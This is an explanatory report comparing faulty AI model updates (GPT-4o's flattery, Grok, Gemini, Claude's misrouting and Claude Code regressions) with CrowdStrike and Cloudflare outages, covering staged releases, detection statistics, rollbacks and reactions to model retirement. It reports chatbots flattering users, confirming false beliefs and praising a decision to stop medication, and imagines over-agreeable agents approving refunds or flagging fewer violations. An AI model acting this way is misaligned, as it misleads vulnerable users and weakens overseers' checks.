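CrowdStrike calculated these percentages by comparing the number of sensors online with the number before the update, and both numbers included computers that had never crashed. If Falcon ran on 50 million Windows computers (an invented total), a 1% shortfall would be 500,000 machines, or about 6% of the 8.5 million that crashed. But the number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the shortfall on 29 July may have had little to do with the outage. The figure shows that the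 recovery was nearly complete, but not how many computers were still waiting for repair.

Users of a hosted model don't have to repair anything, because the operator's correction applies to everyone. The central control that let the fault spread is also an advantage of hosted AI over software on customers' machines.

Cloudflare's repair plan describes several ways for a system to respond to bad data, which also apply to the AI cases. The system can return to the last version that worked ("fail stale"), continue with a reduced service ("fail open") or stop the service ("fail close"). OpenAI returned to an earlier model, xAI stopped the Grok bot, and Google stopped Gemini's images of people while leaving the rest of the chatbot running. Cloudflare's software can now select a response automatically because it can detect a file it is unable to read, whereas people at the AI companies had to decide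 that the output was bad before the companies could respond.

Central repair also requires that the operator can reach its own systems. During Cloudflare's outages, its security controls blocked some engineers from using the tools they needed. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that was also down. In April 2026 the company held a drill in which more than 200 staff practised getting into its systems during an emergency. None of the three AI companies reported a problem like this.

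### How faults spread from one system to another

ChatGPT's fault involved far more people than CrowdStrike's, since OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time. But CrowdStrike's update crashed computers that were part of larger systems, and those systems stopped too. An airline, for example, has to ground flights when it can't use its computers. Cloudflare's fault spread similarly within the company, from the bot detector to the main traffic software, and then to a storage service and the login systems that relied on it.

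The chatbots' errors mostly had no effect beyond the conversation unless the user acted on them. Many users laughed at a flattering answer about a business plan or posted it online. This limited the damage, though not for people who were ill or isolated and inclined to believe what they read. The comparison with CrowdStrike is therefore misleading if it suggests that a bad chatbot update would bring down hospitals or airports. In a small exception, one bot's error reached another when Grok 4 picked up the earlier bot's "MechaHitler" joke from the web.

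This protection is weaker when models work as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by using other programs, for example to edit files, send messages or place orders. An agent's output often goes into another program with no person reading it. If an update made the model too agreeable, the agent might approve a refund it should have questioned, and the payment system would send the money. If many companies used the same model, their agents could start making the same mistake on the same day. A second agent that checks the first would be little help if it ran on the same faulty model.

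Cloudflare's false bot scores are a modest example of how this could look. The scores were wrong but still valid numbers, so customers' blocking rules acted on them automatically. A program can easily check that a file has no more than 200 entries, but checking that a reasonable-looking decision is correct is much harder and takes more than ordinary checks on the data's format.

There are also reasons to expect less trouble. Companies that build agents can use a dated snapshot of a model, and they can require a person's approval for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse. Some agents' mistakes will also be more obvious than flattery, because users will complain about a program that doesn't run or an order that goes to the wrong address. How much worse agents make a faulty update therefore depends on what they are allowed to do unsupervised and on whether the results are checked.

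Cloudflare now uses AI agents to help prevent another outage. They check all changes to its code against a set of written rules, including one against the programming shortcut that made its software crash on the oversized feature file. A person also reviews any change that may break a rule. If an update to the underlying model made the agents more lenient, they would flag fewer violations, and Cloudflare's programmers would seem to be writing better code. The company's staged releases would still catch a change that caused errors, but a change that produced wrong scores without causing errors could get past both the agents and the staged releases.

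## How many people a fault reaches and what a trial release can detect

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare turned to staged releases after their outages, and in April 2026 Anthropic promised more of them for Claude Code, its programming tool. Simple arithmetic shows how much harm a release to a small first group prevents and how large that group must be to reveal a fault.

### Users, rate and time

To estimate how many people a fault harms, multiply three numbers:

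people harmed = users exposed × rate of harm per user per week × weeks of exposure

In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Nobody has measured how often any of the faulty chatbots harmed users, so this example assumes that a faulty version harms one user in 100,000 each week. At that rate, a week of full release would harm 5,000 people. Half a week, about as long as most people had the flattering GPT-4o, would harm 2,500. A release to 1% of users would reach 5 million people and harm 50 of them in a week. With ChatGPT's latest figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, a week of full release would harm 12,000.

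The rate must count only harm that would not have happened without the fault. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users, or 70 in every 100,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a faulty version raises that to 71, it has harmed one person in every 100,000.

The formula also treats people and weeks as interchangeable, so a million users for one week count the same as 100,000 users for ten. That works for a crash, which does its damage the first time a user encounters it. But a delusion may build up over months of conversation, so ten weeks with a flattering chatbot could be much more than ten times as bad as one week.

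### One shared version or ten

Suppose N people use chatbots and each new version has probability p of being faulty. If everyone has the same version, all N people get the fault with probability p and nobody gets it otherwise, so the average number exposed is pN. If the users are instead divided into k equal groups, each with its own independently made version, each group has N/k people and an average exposure of pN/k. The total across the k groups is still pN, so dividing the users doesn't reduce the average number exposed.

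It does reduce the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. One group's exposure has a variance of (N/k)²p(1−p). The variances of independent quantities add up, so the total is k times that, or N²p(1−p)/k. With 500 million users and p = 1%, the difference looks like this:

| | One shared version | Ten independent versions |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people who get a fault | 5 million | 5 million |
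| Chance that at least one version is faulty | 1% | 9.6% |
| People who get each fault | 500 million | 50 million |
| Chance that more than 50 million people get a fault | 1% | 0.4% |
| Standard deviation (square root of the variance) | 50 million | 16 million |

The 9.6% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰. With ten versions, faults come nearly ten times as often and each reaches a tenth as many people.

Whether one shared version or ten separate versions is better depends on how the damage grows with the number of people affected. Bad advice harms people one by one, so the expected harm is the same either way. But a hospital whose system fails can send patients to one whose system works, unless both have the same fault, in which case the damage grows faster than the number of people affected. If it grows with the square of that number, the expected damage is proportional to 0.01N² for the shared version and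 0.00109N² for the ten, about a ninth as much. However, faults cost more to investigate and repair with ten versions, because they need nearly ten times as many investigations.

The probability p may also differ between the two columns. A company that spreads its testers over ten versions will probably test each one less well. If p then doubles to 2%, twice as many people get a fault on average, though a fault that reaches everyone remains extremely unlikely.

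### The warning about single points of failure

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, warns that reliance on a few models creates "single points of failure". A small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can spread to every application that depends on it. The arithmetic supports this warning about the worst case, but it doesn't show that shared models expose more people to faults on average.

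That would require p to be higher for shared models, and Bengio and colleagues give a reason it might be. Developers can't see all the uses that other companies make of a widely used model, so they can't test it for all of them. But such a model also has many more users to report its faults.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) is the best-argued defence of shared algorithms. (This is Manish Raghavan of MIT, not the Google executive who explained Gemini's images.) Researchers call a whole field's reliance on one algorithm "monoculture", by analogy with farmland that grows a single crop. Critics fear that if every employer uses the same hiring algorithm, anyone it rejects will never find work.

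Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same. If two firms with one job each both rank three candidates in the order A, B, C, the first firm hires A, the second has to hire B, and C gets no job. If the firms rank the candidates differently, one person still gets no job. Before anyone knows the rankings, C's risk is also one third in both cases, because C gets no job in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate ones.

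This works because a firm can't hire someone who already has a job elsewhere. Chatbot faults have no such limit. One user getting a flattering answer doesn't stop others from getting one, so 500 million people can all get the bad version. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their argument weakens without scarcity. Every film jury can honour the same actor, for example, so a shared ranking would probably leave more actors without a prize. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. They examine three objections, which concern exclusion, people's control over their own prospects, and lost information. None of these is about a fault that affects everyone in the same week. Their defence may well be right about hiring, but it does little to answer the warning about single points of failure.

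Some of their other points do apply to chatbots. They argue that a single algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination, because the results depend directly on one ranking. Similarly, in April 2025 hundreds of millions of people used the same flattering model, so their complaints were all about that model. If they had been using ten different versions, the complaints would have been split among those versions.

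Hedden and Raghavan find the most compelling objection to monoculture to be that it limits learning. If everyone follows the same ranking, nobody discovers the good options that it placed too low. In their simulations, separate groups found the better of two options more often than one big group did. A company whose users all have the same version has a similar problem, because it has nothing to compare that version with. An A/B test provides a comparison by temporarily giving some users a different version.

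Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that separate algorithms are independent, since developers train them on overlapping data, and Bengio and colleagues think that separately developed models may share weaknesses. If the faults of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for unrelated faults and 1 for faults that always coincide, the variance becomes N²p(1−p) × [1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ]. With ten versions and ρ = 0.5, 55% of the shared version's variance remains, and adding more versions cannot bring it below half.

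Measuring ρ is hard. Earlier researchers had found that language models agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-examined the answers of 72 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and much of this excess agreement disappeared after allowing for some questions being harder than others. But the same method made OpenAI's models look independent of one another when the comparison included no other company's models, which is hard to believe because they probably share a design and training data. So a low measured correlation can mean that the models are different, or only that the comparison included too little variety to show how alike they are.

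The most important question for updates is whether versions go wrong at the same time. OpenAI's update of April 2025 didn't change any competitor's model, so faults in different companies' chatbots are probably close to independent from one week to the next, but much less so over the longer term. Every model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tended to side with the user, so a person who changed chatbots to escape flattery would have found it in the new one too.

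### What a trial without a single case rules out

Suppose a company gives a new version to n randomly chosen users for a week and sees no case of harm. If the true rate of harm is r, each user has a chance of 1 − r of coming through unharmed, and the chance that all n do is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which a trial like this would have only a 5% chance of showing no cases:

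(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The company can say only that the true rate is below 3/n, with 95% confidence.

| Users in a week's trial with no case | Rate of harm still possible | People that rate would harm in a week among 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 1.5 million |
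| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 150,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 million | 1 in 1.7 million | 300 |

A trial release therefore needs about 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of including even one case of a 1-in-100,000 harm. A trial on 1% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 would have far exceeded that, with 5 million people. For a service with a million users, a 1% trial would reach only 10,000 people and have a 90% chance of including no cases.

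A trial release can reveal a rare harm only by harming some of the people in it. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, a trial of 300,000 people harms three of them on average. A rarer harm requires a larger trial for the same chance of detection, so the average number of people harmed is still three.

The calculation so far assumes that the company notices every case, but most people who are harmed never click a thumbs-down button, and the company may not connect a hospital stay with a conversation. If it notices one case in ten, it needs a trial of 3 million users, 30 of whom will be harmed, before it can count on seeing at least one case. If it notices one in a hundred, there is a 61% chance that it sees no cases in a week even at ChatGPT's 1% stage, where 5 million people use the update and 50 are harmed.

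Harms that also occur without the fault are much harder to detect. For example, if a faulty version raised the number of people who show signs of psychosis or mania from 70 in 100,000 to 71, the company would need about 110 million users in each group to detect the increase. This estimate uses the usual formula for comparing two groups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. The two groups together would have included almost half of ChatGPT's users in April 2025. In practice, A/B tests can't find a small increase in a common kind of crisis, so a company has to look for the model behaviour that might cause it, in other tests or in samples of conversations.

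A trial also has to run long enough for the harm to develop. If that takes months, a one-week trial will miss it, even with 5 million people.

### When the measure rewards the fault

A larger sample reduces chance error, but it can't make up for measuring the wrong thing. Suppose users approve of 70% of the old version's answers and 72% of the new version's, and that the extra two points come entirely from flattery. With 10,000 rated answers for each version, the gap is about three times the usual chance variation, and most analysts would accept it as real. With a million for each, the gap is about 31 times that variation. The larger trial gives stronger evidence that people like the new version, which is true, but it also makes the company more confident that it should release it. OpenAI was misled in this way by its trial of the flattering GPT-4o.

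A measure can also miss a fault without rewarding it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models. Someone who checked the answers in a few dozen conversations would find errors this frequent.

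The size of the trial was therefore not the obstacle with GPT-4o. If a new version flatters people in 20% of conversations and the old one in 10% (these rates are also invented), raters who read about 200 conversations from each have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company needs trials with hundreds of thousands of people to detect rare harms, but it can detect a common fault with a far smaller trial if it knows what to count.

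### Claude's misrouted requests in August 2025

A fault that reaches only some users can last for weeks. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's software began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's account of the episode, puts the share at first at about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong place. The share peaked at 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*. The fault ended on 4 September, according to Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), which also gives 5 August as the start and 29 August as the date it grew worse.

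The share of requests affected by a fault can understate how many people it reached. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server, because people who program with Claude send many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, about 30% of people would be affected within 45 messages. The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. This concentrated the fault in certain conversations, so some people found Claude consistently worse while their colleagues noticed nothing.

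An example with invented numbers shows why Anthropic could overlook this for more than three weeks. Suppose a service with a million users gets about 1,000 complaints a day, with a typical chance variation of 32, and a fault doubles the complaints from anyone who encounters it. If 0.8% of users encounter it, the total rises to 1,008, which is within the normal variation. If 16% do, it rises to 1,160, which is enough to be noticed. Actual negative reports about Claude also jumped on 29 August. But if the company had known from the start which 8,000 users were affected and had counted their complaints separately, it would have seen 112 in a week instead of the usual 56, a difference very unlikely to be chance.

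McAllister writes that Anthropic had no clear way to connect reports with recent changes to its systems, so even on 29 August it wasn't obvious that the reports were linked to that day's traffic change. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which protects users but makes faults like this one slower to find.

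Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, in software that helps choose each next word, sometimes discarded the most likely word. Since December 2024, a workaround for what Anthropic took to be a different problem had hidden this error. Anthropic removed the workaround on 26 August because it thought it had fixed the cause. The three faults produced different symptoms in different models, so together they looked like a random decline in quality.

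From 25 to 28 August, Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests after Anthropic rolled out new software for running its models. Anthropic reversed the rollout after 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*). Willison found the case notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. Companies get such complaints all the time, so they have some reason to wait before believing them.

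The August fault is also relevant to the warning about single points of failure. People can use Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's, Amazon's or Google's hosting services. The misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. One model can run on systems that fail separately, which gives its users some of the benefit of independent versions. Separate systems wouldn't have helped against a fault in the model's weights, because all three services run the same weights.

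Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating complaints.

### Claude Code's three changes of March and April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic again had to explain weeks of complaints. According to its postmortem of 23 April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes had made Claude Code and two related products worse. Businesses using the models through the API were unaffected.

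| What Anthropic changed | Dates (2026) | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| It cleared old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude was forgetful and repetitive |
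| It added length limits to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Claude wrote worse code |

The first change lowered Claude's default effort from high to medium, because at high effort Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program, and users could switch back, though most kept the new default. Anthropic knew that quality would drop but misjudged how much users would mind, and it later called the decision the wrong trade-off.

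The second change contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also keeps recent conversations in a cache, a temporary store that makes the next request cheaper. The cached copy is gone after an hour without activity, so Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning once at that point, to make the session cheaper and faster to resume. Because of the bug, the program kept dropping reasoning at every later turn, leaving Claude with less and less record of why it was doing what it did. The repeated deletions also made the cache useless, which is probably why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

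This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and Anthropic's own staff, who use the product daily. It appeared only when someone resumed a session after leaving it for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find, one of which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

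The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. It tested the line for several weeks and found no loss in its evaluations. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the line in place, and Anthropic removed it.

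A loss of that size is easy to miss. If a model solves about 70% of the 500 programming tasks in an evaluation, two separate runs of that model would typically differ by about three percentage points by chance. Giving both versions identical tasks reduces the noise, but the company still needs many tasks or repeated runs. For the same reason, one 3% drop among many lines and many evaluations would be weak evidence by itself. Both models showed the drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and Anthropic believes that the line had an outsized effect on Claude's abilities.

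### Why the causes stayed hidden for weeks

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and had removed the last of the three faults by 20 April. It wrote that each change affected "a different slice of traffic on a different schedule", so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

The timing of the faults, shown in the table, must have been confusing. In early April, a user who had kept the default effort setting and returned to a session left idle over lunch had two faults at once. A colleague who had switched back to high effort and never left a session idle had neither. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April, but sessions kept losing their reasoning for three more days. Anyone who judged the first repair by the number of complaints could have concluded that the changed default had been harmless. The latest version had none of the three faults from 10 to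 16 April. The third fault then arrived with a new model, which gave people another explanation for any change they noticed.

Users were angry at the delay. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that some felt "gaslit" by the company's first response, which had implied that nothing was wrong. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent and pointed to its postmortem. Its early uncertainty was understandable, since its own tests at first reproduced none of the problems. But the postmortem came at the end, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was transparent in the weeks before.

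Outsiders were better at detecting the faults when they kept records. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from reading the code first towards editing it straight away. Because her audit measured what Claude did, it didn't have to separate justified complaints from ordinary ones. InfoQ notes that the postmortem doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, though the symptoms fit well with the three causes it gives. Anthropic credited the discovery of the faults to users who had sent specific reports or posted reproducible examples.

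The company then announced tighter controls. More of its staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. For every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the company will run a broad set of evaluations on each model and keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model. Any change that might make Claude less capable will run for a "soak period" before wider release and then roll out gradually.

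Anthropic's promise about testing prompts goes further than anything OpenAI or xAI has published about testing theirs, and such testing might well have caught the length limit. A soak period would have helped against the caching bug only if somebody had been checking whether the model forgot things in resumed sessions. It's harder to be confident about the evaluations in general, because Anthropic had already promised more sensitive ones in September 2025. However, that promise followed faults in the systems that run the models, while the 2026 faults were in the product built around them.

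### When staging helps and when it delays detection

In the earlier example, a fault harms one user in 100,000 each week. If a company releases the faulty version to all 500 million users and withdraws it after half a week, it harms 2,500 people. If the company first gives the version to 1% of users for a week, and has probability d of discovering the fault there, the expected number of people harmed is 50 + (1 − d) × 2,500. Staging therefore reduces the expected harm if d is above only 2%. For CrowdStrike's file, d would have been close to 1, far above that threshold.

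But after a trial that shows nothing wrong, the company's staff have evidence that the version is fine, and they may take longer to believe the first complaints. If that doubles the time to withdrawal from half a week to a week, the expected harm becomes 50 + (1 − d) × 5,000. The company then needs a better than even chance of finding the fault in the first stage to match a release without stages. With GPT-4o, d was close to zero for OpenAI's measurements of approval, and the good results contributed to the company's decision to overrule its expert testers.

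Slow detection matters less while the exposed share is small. From 5 to 29 August 2025, Anthropic misrouted about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, equivalent to about a fifth of one day's traffic. Even if the share had then stayed at its peak of 16% until 4 September, the total for the month would have been equivalent to misrouting every request for little more than a day. ChatGPT's users had the flattering version of GPT-4o for three to four days. A fault affecting 1% of users would have to last most of a year to do as much harm, assuming equal daily harm per user, though those users could reasonably object to bearing it for that long.

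When a company runs several staged releases at the same time, it can miss faults that arise only when the changes are combined. If three changes each go to a separately chosen 1% of users, only one user in a million has all three. The company may find each change harmless and then release a combination that almost nobody has tried. Anthropic wrote that the length limit did its damage "in combination with other prompt changes", and the flattering version of GPT-4o also combined changes that had looked good separately. A final stage that tests all the changes together before the full release would close this gap.

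The company can still identify which change caused a problem when several overlap, however. If it chooses at random who gets each change and records who got it, it can compare people who have the change with people who don't, even while other changes are under way. Each complaint is then evidence for or against a particular change being the cause. Anthropic's April 2026 list of controls doesn't include such a record, although in September 2025 the company had identified the lack of a link between complaints and changes as a problem.

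## Undoing a change, and what cannot be undone

Once a company knows which change caused a fault, it can usually fix the fault for all users at once by editing the system prompt, restoring an earlier model or switching off the faulty feature.

| Remedy | Time to take effect | How much of the fault it removes | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the system prompt | Minutes | All of it if the prompt was the cause, otherwise part of it | Usually little, though the edit can alter unrelated answers |
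| Restoring an earlier model | Hours to about a day | Whatever the new model added | The new model's improvements |
| Switching a feature off | Minutes | All of it, while the feature stays off | The whole feature, including its harmless uses |

OpenAI first edited the system prompt of the flattering GPT-4o, then restored the previous version of the model. The prompt edit alone would have told the model not to flatter without undoing the training that made it do so. But when a line in the prompt causes the problem, as the length limit in Claude Code did, deleting that line fixes it completely.

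Switching a feature off requires the least understanding of what went wrong. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people before it knew how to fix the problem, though the feature took six months to return. This remedy only works if the faulty part can be switched off separately from the rest of the product, so OpenAI could not have used it to fix ChatGPT's tone.

A company can also train a corrected model, which takes longest because the new model has to go through all the usual checks. OpenAI did this as well. During the rollback, Altman wrote that the company was working on more fixes to the model's personality, as Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported.

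### Why a full rollback takes time

Restoring a model means loading it onto machines that are busy answering people. Suppose a service has 1,000 servers and needs 900 of them at its busiest hour. It can take out 100 at a time. If each batch needs two hours to finish its current conversations, load the old model and pass a check, the ten batches take 20 hours. With only 50 servers to spare, the job takes 40 hours. With a complete second set of servers it takes two, but the company then pays for twice as many machines as it normally uses. (All these numbers are invented.)

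OpenAI slowed its rollback to avoid introducing new problems, and has not said that a shortage of machines also slowed it. Its caution was reasonable because a rollback is itself a release to everyone. The old model has to work with the current prompt, filters and memory, and that combination may be untested. In July 2025, xAI's retired instructions showed how badly old parts can behave in a newer system.

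The company must also have kept the old version. Storing it is easy, since a model of a few hundred gigabytes fits on an ordinary disk. Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that companies almost never delete a retired model completely, and that at least one keeps its old models in cold storage. But the company has to assign servers to a stored model before anyone can use it again.

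Restoring an earlier version of a model also restores its faults. OpenAI's chief executive said that the March version of GPT-4o, which the company restored, was also too flattering. A rollback removes good changes too. The withdrawn update had included work on memory and fresher data, and users lost any improvements that work had made. Engineers have to retrain a model to remove just one of the changes made in training, so a company that combines many changes in one update has to withdraw them together.

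### Central repair and copies that nobody can recall

Even with these limits, central control helps greatly in an emergency because the provider can repair the service for everyone with one decision, without the machine-by-machine work that followed the CrowdStrike outage.

Suppose instead that 500 million people each had their own copy of a faulty model, and that each month half of the remaining users replaced theirs. After six months, nearly 8 million people would still be using the faulty model. Some would never replace it, because they hadn't heard of the fault or because they liked the model as it was.

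The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. The developer can later take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies that people have already saved, modified and passed on. Paul Roetzer, founder of the Marketing AI Institute, made this point when discussing the GPT-4o rollback, saying that with an open-source model, "you can't roll these things back."

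Roetzer is right about the developer, but anyone who runs an open model can go back to an older version, which a ChatGPT user cannot do. A company that hosts an open model can also roll it back for all its own customers. A new open version reaches only the people who choose to install it, so a fault in it spreads more slowly. The developer's inability to recall an open model matters most when a fault is dangerous and some people want to keep it, for example if the model will help with something its developer meant it to refuse, because the developer then has no remedy.

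### How GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

Central control also lets a company take away a version that people want to keep. OpenAI did so on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Users lost the old models as soon as their accounts got GPT-5, and their old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

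OpenAI removed the menu of models because many people had never used it and so stayed on GPT-4o, by then more than a year old, without trying the better models. GPT-5 was supposed to choose a suitable model for each request automatically.

Users began complaining at once. One Reddit user whom Willison quotes had relied on GPT-4o for creative work, "emotional nuance" and roleplay, and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt that work. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, described a surge of complaints over the first weekend. Some of the anger was due to a malfunction. In a note that Willison (2025) reposted, Altman wrote that the automatic switching had broken for much of the first day and had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

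| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI begins to replace it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT |
| 8 August 2025 | Altman promises to bring it back for subscribers to the Plus plan |
| 12 August 2025 | Altman announces that all paying users have it in their menu again |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | It leaves ChatGPT |
| 3 April 2026 | Businesses and universities lose it in their custom GPTs (chatbots they have set up inside ChatGPT) |
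| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date of its first API snapshot, from May 2024 |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned shutdown of its last two dated text snapshots in the API |

OpenAI reversed its decision within about a day. It could probably do this quickly because it was still running GPT-4o for developers. But GPT-5 stayed the default, and free users did not get GPT-4o back.

When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement of GPT-4o, it said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered the warmth and creative support people had missed, with settings to adjust them, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calculates that this is about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, who numbered about 900 million that month, the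 figure would be about 900,000.

The percentage also makes demand look smaller than it was, because only people who paid could choose the model. If one user in twelve paid, as in December 2026, 0.1% of all users would be about 1.2% of those with a choice, which is still a small minority. The figure also excludes free users who would have liked GPT-4o.

In August, Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o. People using it in ChatGPT got 15 days' notice. Developers got three months for the last two text snapshots, although OpenAI's page listing them sets a six-month minimum for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. The page gives no reason for the shorter period.

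The #Keep4o campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November, some users called its replacement inferior.

### What studies of users' reactions can show

Researchers have measured the reaction to GPT-5 mostly from people's posts about it. The largest study, *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), covers 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025. The researchers used a language model to identify which AI models each post mentioned and whether it was positive, neutral or negative. They then compared posts about a company's models from equal periods before and after each of its releases.

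After the release of GPT-5, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 points, the worst result for any OpenAI release in the study. Some people wrote about losing a companion, and others about writing and coding routines that no longer worked. Complaints about removed features fell sharply after GPT-5.1 came out, a drop the researchers describe as a partial recovery.

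The general trend explains little of this jump. Negative posts about OpenAI rose by about 0.12 points a week over the whole period, so two neighbouring ten-week periods would differ by only 1.2 points from the trend alone. It is hard to tell which part of the release people were reacting to, because the new model, the loss of the old ones and the broken switching all happened at once. Negative posts can also rise when nobody has lost anything. They rose by 16 points after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, mainly because so many new users ran into errors and downtime.

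In the Harvard study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues looked more directly for grief. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), they analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. One was the arrival of GPT-5. The other came in February 2023, when Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, abruptly removed erotic roleplay after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adults outside Italy lost the feature too.

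| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both apps wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The stronger reaction to Replika makes sense, since people use it for intimacy, but advance notice may also have mattered. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 beforehand, whereas Replika's users lost a feature without warning.

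De Freitas calls the updates natural experiments because the company chose the date, so users' moods didn't determine when the change came. A sudden shift in posts right after an update is therefore good evidence that the update changed what people posted. It is weaker evidence of how many people felt worse, because upset people post more. If 20 of every 100 posts are negative and the update brings in 19 extra negative posts, the negative share rises to 33% even if nobody who was already posting has changed their mind.

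The last row of the table covers only posts that already expressed a loss, so it does not mean that 15% of ChatGPT's users had mental health problems. De Freitas noted that the study measures words, not clinical conditions, and that Reddit users are a self-selected group. He expects average users to react too, though less strongly.

Both studies use Reddit and cover the same weeks, so they probably share many posts and can't count as independent confirmation. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University instead studied 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign on X. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, she found that people grieved the loss much as they would the death of a friend. She chose posts from a protest, so they can't show how common this grief was beyond the protesters.

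There is strong evidence that removing a model distresses some people. Nobody has measured how many of them became ill or determined whether the removal caused their illness.

### What a rollback does not reach

Restoring an old model changes only the answers that come afterwards. Someone who stopped taking medication after ChatGPT praised the decision will not start again just because OpenAI has changed the model, and may never learn that the praise came from a fault in the model. A company that stores conversations could search for the worst answers and warn the people who got them, though this would mean looking through private chats.

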